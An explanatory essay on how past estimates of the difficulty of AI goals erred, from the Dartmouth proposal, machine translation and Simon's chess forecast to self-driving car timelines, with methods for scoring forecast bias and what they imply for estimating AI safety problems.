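# Past estimates of how hard AI goals would be: which way they erred, and what that implies for AI safety

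## What does it mean for an estimate of difficulty to be biased?

A difficulty estimate is a judgement, stated or implied, of how much time or effort a goal will take. Such estimates have been wrong in both directions in artificial intelligence (AI). Machine translation took decades longer than its first proposers expected, while programs mastered the board game Go years before most forecasters thought they would. These errors matter to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because its main problems remain unsolved and researchers disagree widely about how much work they need. A reader who believes that AI researchers usually underestimate their problems will trust an optimistic safety plan less than a reader who believes they usually overestimate them. Checking either belief requires establishing what each estimate was about and how to score it.

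### Effort, date and feasibility

In an essay on choosing between research problems, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the difficulty of a problem as a threshold D. The problem stays unsolved until people have spent D resources on it, and then they solve it completely. Real research is messier, since resources vary in quality and luck plays a part. But the model separates difficulty from the date of success and from whether any amount of effort would be enough.

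The date depends on both D and how fast the inputs grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human-level abilities, and then when developers would have that much. The forecast assumed that "effective compute" (available computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to later data, it grew 10.7-fold a year.

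Suppose a forecaster estimates that a goal needs a trillion times the effective compute available at the start, and expects effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. They would then forecast that developers will reach the goal in 21.6 years. If effective compute instead grows 10.7-fold a year, developers reach it in 11.7 years. Even if the goal really needs a hundred times more compute than estimated, the faster growth gets them there in 13.6 years, eight years ahead of the forecast. A goal exactly as hard as expected can also arrive decades late if funding falls sharply.

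Even a forecaster with no view on the technology gets different answers depending on how they measure past effort. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimated the chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence by 2036, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. The central estimate was 4% with past effort measured in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computation. The last two were higher mainly because Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to keep growing quickly, so that a large share of all the effort ever made would fall in the next few years.

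An estimate of difficulty should include a separate probability that the goal is impossible, because for a long time observers can't distinguish an impossible goal from a very hard one that nobody has achieved yet. Davidson's central case assigns a 10% probability to artificial general intelligence being impossible, and the most sceptical case assigns 20%.

### The error ratio

The error ratio is the actual time or effort divided by the estimate. A ratio of 4 means the goal took four times as long as estimated. The ratio is above 1 for a late goal and below 1 for an early one. Here are five invented goals.

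| Goal | Estimate (years) | Outcome (years) | Error ratio | Logarithm of the ratio (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 1/4 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | −1 |
| E | 5 | not reached after 40 | at least 8 | at least 3 |

A plain average of ratios of outcome to estimate can mislead, because the ratio for a late goal can be any number above 1, while the ratio for an early goal must lie between 0 and 1. Excluding E for now, the other four ratios average 1.69, as if goals took 69% longer than estimated. If we instead divide each estimate by its outcome, the average is again 1.69, which would mean that the estimates were too long.

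Taking the logarithm of each ratio removes the problem. In base 2, each doubling of the time adds one and each halving subtracts one, so four times too long (+2) and four times too short (−2) cancel. The mean logarithm for A to D is 0, which converts back to a ratio of 1, meaning no bias in either direction. In *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, Jørgensen recommends the logarithm of actual over estimated effort wherever large errors are likely, because it has this symmetry. He takes the median of the logarithms instead of the mean.

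Nobody has reached goal E, so its error ratio has only a lower bound. A historian who scores only finished goals will leave E out and report that the estimators were unbiased. Including E at its lower bound raises the mean logarithm to 0.6, a typical ratio of about 1.5, and the mean will keep rising for as long as E stays open. The median is more informative here. Across all five goals it is 2, the ratio of goal C, which took twice its estimate. The median will stay at 2 however long E takes, because E's ratio is already above it.

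Leaving out unfinished goals distorts the record most for recent goals. Of the goals that researchers set five years ago and expected to take ten years, any that are already finished were finished early.

Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, and it occurs in medical research whenever a study ends before every patient has had the event of interest. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients with a true median time to the event of 25, in a set-up that leaves about 31% of cases unfinished on average. Dropping the unfinished cases gave a median of 22.06. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each patient as still waiting up to the last observation, gave 25.09. *Too much information* applies the method to problems instead of patients, using logical formulas that a solver program had not solved when the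 experimenters stopped it.

It does assume that the event will eventually happen. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant data in which analysts treated patients who had died as if they might still relapse. This raised the estimated five-year probability of relapse to 0.515, when the correct figure was 0.316. Like those deaths, a goal that someone proves impossible should be counted separately, because it can't be achieved later.

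### Bias and spread

The direction of bias is whether the estimates in a defined set tend to be too early or too late. Spread is how much their errors vary. The estimates for goals A to D show no bias, but they typically miss by a factor of three (the root mean square of the logarithms). If every goal in another set took exactly twice as long as estimated, those estimates would have a strong bias and no spread, and the next estimate should be doubled. Doubling would not improve estimates like those for A to D. Their estimators should keep the central figure but give a range around it, so that "ten years" becomes something like three to thirty.

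Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, applies the distinction between bias and random error to cost forecasts for transport projects. If the errors came from poor data and poor models, they should scatter around zero. Instead, costs overran by an average of 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, and forecasts did not improve over the seventy years of data. Flyvbjerg attributes the overruns to optimism and deliberate understatement of costs. The usual remedy, described in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), is to add an uplift to every estimate, a percentage based on past overruns.

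When there are many forecasters, *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing bias from their forecasts before combining them. Averaging the forecasts of a thousand experts reduces the effect of their individual errors, but it doesn't remove an error they all share.

A small record is rarely enough to establish a bias. For the five invented goals, with E at its lower bound, the mean logarithm is 0.6 and its standard error is about 0.9, so an analyst could not tell which way the estimators tend to err.

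Some apparent bias comes from not knowing what an estimate meant. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, report asking software developers what they had meant by a figure they had just given. For 37% it was the effort needed if nothing unexpected happened, for 27% the most likely effort, and for 5% the median; 9% had given a safe figure, and 22% did not know. In a hypothetical project that Jørgensen works through, the most likely effort is 162 hours and the median is 209, because delays can lengthen a project much more than luck can shorten it. An estimator who says 162 hours has correctly named the most likely value, yet half of all such projects will take at least 1.29 times as long. A modest tendency to overrun is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, though a typical ratio of 4 between actual and estimated effort would need another explanation.

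### What counts as reaching the goal

Suppose forecasters predicted that machine surgeons were twenty years away. A laboratory demonstrates one successful operation after ten years, the machines match expert surgeons after twenty-five, and ordinary hospitals use them after forty-five. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.5, 1.25 or 2.25, depending on which event the scorer picks. The same estimate can therefore count as too long or too short, and a scorer who picks the event after seeing the outcome can get either answer.

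Forecasters put these events far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a large expert survey whose median date for high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that can outperform people at every task, was 2047. In the same survey, the date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 69 years later, in 2116. The fair procedure is to take the definition from the forecaster's original words and, where those are vague, to give the ratio under each plausible reading.

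### Difficulty priors and reference classes

A difficulty prior is a probability distribution over how much effort a problem needs, adopted before seeing detailed evidence about it. AI safety researchers already use informal ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger discusses a scale from Chris Olah, his colleague at the AI company Anthropic, for the difficulty of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Its levels, from easiest to hardest, are trivial, building the steam engine, running the Apollo programme, settling the P versus NP question in theoretical computer science, and impossible. Hubinger thinks it very possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. *How hard a problem is alignment?* points out that putting numbers on such a view first requires working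 out how hard each of the comparison projects was.

Cotton-Barratt suggests a simple numerical prior for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. The log-uniform prior gives equal probability to each tenfold range of effort. If x is the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem and y the most, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

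Suppose x is 100 researcher-years and y is 1,000,000. That span contains four tenfold ranges, each with a 25% chance of containing the required effort, so the chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years is 25%. Another 1,000 researcher-years would double the total, and each doubling adds only 7.5 percentage points.

If 10,000 researcher-years go by without a solution, the two lower ranges are ruled out and the two upper ones rise to 50% each. If the prior had also reserved 10% for the possibility that the problem has no solution, that probability would rise to 18%. This update is crude because it ignores what people tried. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a problem-solver who cannot tell whether a failed attempt means the problem is hard or the approach was bad. Ten thousand researcher-years of work on one mistaken idea should be weaker evidence that the problem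 is hard than the same effort spread across many ideas.

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, which can inform a prior. Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A member of the team asked its curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had already known this base rate but had not used it. The team took eight years, an error ratio of roughly 3 to 5.

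Flyvbjerg explains that, statistically, the method pulls the best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range of uncertainty towards the range of the class. These two corrections can move the chance of early success in opposite directions. If a good reference class showed that problems needed twice the estimated effort, both ends of the earlier prior of 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years would double, and the chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years would fall from 25% to about 17%. If the class showed no bias, but estimates were typically off by a factor of three, one might divide the lower end by three and multiply the upper end by three, and the same chance would rise to about 30%. Either change would also add an 8% to 10% chance that the problem needs more than 1,000,000 researcher-years.

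Two things make this hard to apply to AI safety. First, most records of AI forecasts give dates, so anyone scoring them has to account for growth in funding and computing power before drawing conclusions about effort. Second, a one-off research problem may have no obvious reference class. Cotton-Barratt says this of knowledge problems in general, and Flyvbjerg concedes that the right comparison is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Taken alone, the AI goals that were reached later than forecast would shift a prior for safety problems towards more effort, and those reached earlier would shift it towards less. Which of these records, if either, should shift the prior, and should their disagreement widen it?

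## What did the early AI projects promise, and how late were the results?

The view that AI researchers underestimate their problems rests largely on work from the 1950s and 1960s. People often cite four cases: the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, a summer vision project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), machine translation, and Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion. The promises in the original documents are narrower and more hedged than in most retellings. On most readings, the results still took between 2 and 50 or more times as long as promised.

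### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, four researchers proposed that a group of ten, including themselves, spend two months of the following summer studying what they named artificial intelligence. The four were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky, who had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells; Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory; and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It divided the subject into seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creativity.

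The 1955 Dartmouth proposal called for ten people to spend two months trying to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. It did not promise to solve any of these problems, but it predicted "a significant advance" on at least one of them if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. The planned work came to twenty person-months.

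Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had not signed the proposal, presented the meeting's best-known achievement, the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. According to the biographical memoir *Allen Newell*, they had conceived it in December 1955, well before the summer meeting. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosopher's critique of the field, Dreyfus (1965) credits the program with proving 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. According to an encyclopaedia article also called *Allen Newell*, the meeting was informal, and those who attended led the field for the next two decades.

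Only people had been able to prove theorems before then, so a lenient scorer could say that a significant advance arrived on time, though the summer's work did not produce it. McCarthy was less lenient. At a conference fifty years later, he said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought" (cited in Muehlhauser, 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*).

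Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, go further and call the predictions very wrong, since every task in the proposal was much harder than claimed and none was complete even in 2014. They are in effect reading the proposal as a forecast of machines that use language and form concepts. But the proposal's two months were for the smaller goal of making an advance, so an error ratio based on their reading is close to meaningless. That ratio would be 400 if competent use of language dates to the chatbots of the early 2020s, about 67 years after the proposal.

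Their explanation of why such capable people misjudged the problem does not depend on that figure. The four proposers had a record of getting useful results from simple models of complicated problems, and they assumed the same approach would work for intelligence. Computers already did calculations that had required highly skilled people, so it was natural to expect that parsing English, which any child can do, would be easier still. Nobody had yet noticed what researchers now call Moravec's paradox, that abstract reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take an enormous amount.

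Armstrong and colleagues also blame everyday words such as "abstraction". The proposers understood the word informally, could capture part of its meaning in a formal model, and assumed the rest would follow.

There were grounds for doubt in 1955. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have been the easy part. McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than a lack of machine capacity. The 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues observe that anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. They still think a neutral observer would have rated the proposal as the most reliable estimate then available, and would have asked only that it state more uncertainty.

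### The Summer Vision Project

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) set out a plan for a group at MIT to build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose this goal partly because people could work on the pieces independently. The memo divided the work into ten parts and assigned them to eleven named people, with Gerald Sussman coordinating the meetings. This contradicts the popular story that an MIT professor told a single undergraduate to solve computer vision over the summer of 1966. One of the eleven, Leslie Lamport, confirms in a note on *Summer Vision Programs* that he spent that summer programming for a vision project at MIT. If all eleven worked full time from the date of the memo, 7 July, to the end of August, they had about twenty person-months, as much as the Dartmouth group.

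The plan called for a camera to measure the brightness of each point in a scene through colour filters. One program would group neighbouring points with the same colour or texture into regions. Others would trace the boundary of each region and describe it as a series of straight and curved segments. The last program would compare these descriptions with stored models. The model of a cylinder, for example, had one smooth convex face and another with four sides, two of them parallel straight lines.

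For July, Papert wanted the system to analyse scenes containing only balls, bricks and cylinders. The objects would not overlap, each face would have a single colour or texture, and the background would be plain. The August extensions began with objects of the same shapes but more complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it or a cylindrical battery. Tools and cups came next. The project's final goal was to name objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

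Three and a half years later, MIT had reached roughly the July stage. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which covers some work up to February 1970, describes a complete chain of programs that took a picture and recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks in it. The system could also learn to identify arrangements of blocks such as towers and bridges. But finding the edges of objects was "still a problem", and Minsky and Papert called most past attempts at analysing scenes by computer "rather fruitless". A colleague was still developing a program for scenes such as a bowl of fruit.

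One of their examples shows the difficulty the summer workers had faced. Arnold Griffith measured the light along lines across a picture of three dull white cubes on a dark background, a scene about as simple as the July ones. The measurements showed the outer edges of the cubes, but also a reflection of one cube in another, two shadow boundaries and a spot of dirt on a corner. A program had to tell these apart before it could find where one cube ended and the next began.

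If we count the chain of 1970 as reaching the July subgoal, the work took about 43 months instead of three and a half weeks, a ratio of about 50. The match is loose. Minsky and Papert do not list balls or cylinders among the objects that the chain recognised, but its scenes could include overlapping blocks, which Papert had excluded. The August extensions took far longer if they meant naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs. Programs first did this well in the 2010s, using neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Ratios this high are partly due to the short schedule. A team that misses a three-week deadline by three years has a much higher ratio than a forecaster who misses a ten-year deadline by thirty, though the team's mistake seems no more serious. Papert was also organising summer jobs, and his graduated list of subgoals was a weaker claim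 than a prediction that the group would reach them all.

### Machine translation

The people who forecast a date for automatic translation tied it to a working demonstration. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed officials and reporters a 701 computer that translated Russian into English. *Electronic Translation* (Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954) reports that the computer used six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian words, and that it translated more than sixty sentences, one every six or seven seconds.

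The rules used numerical codes in the dictionary. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, which reverses the English order. *Gyeneral* had the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Other rules chose between two meanings of a word, omitted words or inserted them.

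Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in "five, perhaps three" years, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and take out an English one. He estimated that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general. Chemical and Engineering News' *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) gave the same figure. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected the company to have a special translating machine ready within three to five years, according to a newspaper report that Hutchins (1994) reprinted.

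The demonstration was a poor basis for these estimates. Hutchins (2004) examined its dictionary and rules in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Each Russian word had at most two English equivalents, and the rules checked only neighbouring words. The sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. The linguists had written dictionary entries and codes specifically to make the non-chemistry sentences, which impressed the journalists most, translate correctly. Hutchins calls the demonstration a showcase meant to attract funds, and says that nobody could have extended the program to general text along the same lines.

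The Georgetown researchers soon reached the same view. They received no official support until June 1956, when nearly half of Dostert's five years had passed. A team of more than twenty then examined the 1954 coding for a few months, abandoned it and tried four new, competing methods. In 1962, three years after Dostert's deadline, the project tried to produce useful translations, but people had to correct the output, and the result cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translation.

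That last fact comes from ALPAC (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which investigated the field for its US government funders. The committee defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn machine-readable text into useful text in another language, with no human translation or editing. By that definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". In a test the committee cited, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed sample output, in which a system based on Georgetown's own translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets".

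ALPAC remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable than these samples from a decade later. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the 1954 team had built its program around a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever text they received. The reading tests support the committee's main finding without this comparison.

Dreyfus puts US government spending on translation research up to the mid-1960s at about $16 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, recounts that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, and Nelson (1967) found only a small number of US institutions still working on the problem a year later. The systems that finally succeeded learned from large collections of translated documents instead of following hand-written rules like Georgetown's. From around 1990, researchers built statistical systems, which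 used these collections to estimate how likely a phrase in one language was to correspond to a phrase in another. In the mid-2010s, neural networks trained on similar collections replaced them and produced much more fluent translations.

Armstrong and colleagues note in *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of part of their paper, that by the time they wrote it computers could translate most passages at least understandably. If we take the early 2010s as the date Dostert's forecast came true, the goal took nearly sixty years, about 12 times his longer estimate. By a looser standard it took only about twice that estimate, since ALPAC itself found raw machine output "decipherable for the most part". Neither ratio measures effort well, because American researchers had little money for the work during two of those six decades.

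### Simon's chess forecast

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told the Operations Research Society of America that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The talk, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as their joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, included three other forecasts for the same ten years: a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. The chess forecast is the easiest of the four to score.

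The forecast rested on a little evidence. In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board, and in 1957 another had played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, encouraged by their work on logic and chess programs, added in 1958 that the forecasts about theorems and music would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

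Dreyfus reported that the chess program Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in its last official game, in October 1960. In 1965, two years before the forecast's deadline, he could find no program that played even at amateur level. In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone who had read the articles behind the forecast recalls laughing at it because he "knew too much about chess".

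Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine* that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. That was thirty-nine and a half years after the talk, an error ratio of almost exactly 4. Deep Blue never held the title, so a strict scorer might object to counting the match, but it beat the man who did, and no reasonable choice of date changes the ratio much. The forecast about theorems had also plainly failed by 1967. The other two forecasts are harder to judge, because one depends on which critics you ask and the other on what counts as a theory.

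Some shorter forecasts from the same circle failed sooner. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1957 Erwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation who collected failed predictions, wrote more cautiously that the best estimates he knew of gave five years for a reliable and versatile print reader. In 1963 another translation researcher, Anthony Oettinger, still saw none coming in the foreseeable future. These examples all come from Dreyfus, who was looking for failures. They show that the error was common among prominent researchers, but not how many sound forecasts he passed over.

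### Quotations that make the record look worse

Historians of the period often cite two bolder statements, one from Simon and one from Minsky. If both men meant what the quotations suggest, the early forecasters were much less accurate than the chess case implies. But Muehlhauser traced many such quotations to their sources and found that several are weaker evidence than they seem.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he predicted that people would still hold some jobs by then, and would keep an advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI.

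Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines outperform them least, even if machines are better at everything. His employment forecast was therefore moderate. But his sentence about what machines would be technically capable of means much the same in context as it does alone, and it had proved wrong by 1980.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview decades later he said that the journalist, Brad Darrach, had made it up. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could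 explore the Moon for months without instructions, when by another account it could barely get along a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Minsky's own recollection is not much firmer. He said he had agreed with McCarthy in those days that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for either man saying anything like this dates from 1977, after the early optimism had faded.

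Minsky certainly wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years and the AI systems of 2026 are the first to meet that description, though some people would disagree, the goal took about twice as long as he predicted. Measured against the same date, the disputed *Life* quotation gives a figure of 7 to 19 times as long, so relying on it makes Minsky's error several times larger.

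The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. By 1970 he had moved the date for a machine far cleverer than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimates were too early, and his ranges were far too narrow.

Other people at the time were more careful. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that the period of people and computers working together might last "10 or 500" years before machines could do the thinking alone. In the earliest survey of the field, from 1972, 42% of the computer scientists who replied put human-level systems more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI papers contained no forecast.

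### The critics

Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he had doubts. He suggested at a panel discussion that year that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", one in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. Two years later he wrote that really good translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, which he thought a formidable step. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired ALPAC, was on the same 1961 panel. When Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed computer of the day could read print faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

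Dreyfus made the most detailed case. He saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation: quick success on simple tasks, confident predictions, and then unexpected difficulty. He argued that the pattern would continue, because people think in ways that the programs of the time did not.

Dreyfus used chess as an example. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially, so a program can't examine them all. It needs rules for ignoring unpromising moves, and any such rule will sometimes discard a winning move. Dreyfus thought that strong players instead use a vague awareness of the whole position to notice that one part of the board looks interesting, and only then work through particular moves.

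He thought language posed a deeper problem. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled. People manage because they leave meanings partly open until they need to be precise. A computer that had to fix every meaning exactly could not settle any word until it had settled all the others.

From this he drew up a table of what digital computers could do. He called one group of tasks, including translation and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns, "totally intractable". He expected only a little progress in chess and Go, which he put in another group. He thought significant advances in either group would require computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

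He was right about the pace of progress, and the AI researchers whose work he criticised were wrong. Muehlhauser considers the criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues agree but find this uncomfortable, because they argue that an outsider with no training in computing should have been less reliable than the experts by any standard an observer could have applied in 1965. Muehlhauser guesses that with less than 15 hours of study he might have shared the optimism of the period, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

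Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of computers. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions, the method he thought could not be enough. He had conceded that the obstacle in chess was practical, since a computer could in principle work through every line of play. He made no such concession about language, yet modern translation systems run on digital computers. In his defence, these systems learn from examples and so avoid the method he attacked, in which people write out the meaning of each word. Muehlhauser suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus said the field would need a different kind of machine. In his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert pointed out the flaw in concluding that no algorithm could do something because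 Dreyfus could not imagine how one would.

Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, avoided both mistakes. When ALPAC asked for his opinion, he agreed that machine translation without human editing served no useful purpose at the time. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would "some day" be feasible and economical. But he said it would need basic knowledge that nobody had yet, and that how soon anyone would acquire it was "anybody's guess".

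## Were self-driving cars harder than expected, or easier?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how hard self-driving cars would be to build. In 2004 two economists gave driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not take over. By 2012 Google's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads, and over the next few years executives promised driverless cars by dates they mostly missed. As of late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in 14 US cities, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can.

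### The sceptics and the desert races

Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, restate the argument of their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*. They say a computer can take over a task only if someone can put the information into a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules. The rules can be deductive, such as checking whether a credit card number matches a booking, or inductive, meaning statistical models, including neural networks, fitted to past cases.

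A truck driver turning left against traffic met neither condition. The driver uses sights and sounds from the street and the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel, which are all hard to represent. Even with that information, Levy and Murnane thought it "unlikely we could determine the rules" the driver follows. They put the left turn in their hardest category, along with writing a legal brief, but qualified this with "at least today".

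They expected machine learning to predict mortgage defaults and recognise spoken names, but thought driving was beyond it. They reasoned that because people could not state the rules for driving, a computer could not acquire them. Papert had found a similar mistake in Dreyfus's reasoning.

The first large public test seemed to support them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, 15 finalists qualified for the race on 13 March 2004 and none finished. The best vehicle covered about seven miles. DARPA nevertheless announced a second race the next day and later told Congress that the first had been a success (DARPA 2004). In October 2005, five vehicles from an original field of 195 teams completed a 132-mile desert course (DARPA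 2014). Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

Levy and Murnane could reasonably keep their example in a revision dated May 2006, because an empty desert has no oncoming traffic. But in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, vehicles drove among other cars in a mock city, and six finished. In 2010 Google announced that it had been testing self-driving cars on ordinary roads. In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) call Levy and Murnane's 2004 book "by far the best research and thinking on this topic" at the time, and describe how the technology began to overturn its conclusion within a few years.

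### What the companies promised

Google had some evidence for its optimism. By September 2012, its dozen cars had logged more than 300,000 miles of self-driving without an accident (MPR News, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012). Google co-founder Sergey Brin hoped that self-driving cars would be able to drive on public streets within five years (Jackson, *Google's Self-Driving Cars Made Legal In California*, 2012). But he told reporters that the fleet had gone only about 50,000 miles without a person having to step in for safety, and that this was "not good enough" (Mountain View Voice, 2012).

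Three years later Chris Urmson, who ran the project, gave a timeline of four years for when people could buy such a car. His goal was for his 12-year-old son "not to need a driver's license", which Californians can get at 16. Fortune (2015) also reported that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away.

Ford made its promise in a press release, Lyft's president John Zimmer made his in an essay, and General Motors (GM) and Tesla's Elon Musk made theirs in presentations to investors. Some of those executives soon changed their minds.

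| Date | Promise | Deadline | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin, Google: self-driving cars on public streets | 2017 | Test cars. Google had given one ride with no driver in 2015, and regular driverless testing began a month after the deadline |
| October 2015 | Urmson, Google: a self-driving car that people can buy | 2019 | No such car on sale. A small taxi service near Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver aboard |
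| August 2016 | Ford: a high-volume, fully autonomous car in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers. Argo AI, the developer Ford had funded, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft: autonomous cars providing most Lyft rides | 2021 | A tiny share of rides. Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| November 2017 | GM: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | No service. GM's subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
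| April 2019 | Musk, Tesla: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A driver-assistance system, on trial with a few customers, that needed constant supervision |

These were partly sales pitches from companies that wanted investors and engineers, so they may overstate what the speakers privately believed. But investors did commit real money. At one time they valued Cruise at $30 billion, and in 2023 it had about 600 vehicles in California, Texas and Arizona, according to *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. After one of the vehicles dragged a pedestrian that October, California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

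### The position in late 2026

Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009, became the company Waymo. In October 2020 Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the general public near Phoenix. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas.

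Waymo must report its trips in California to a state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the filings for the third quarter. The cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. During the quarter, the cars had 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact however minor.

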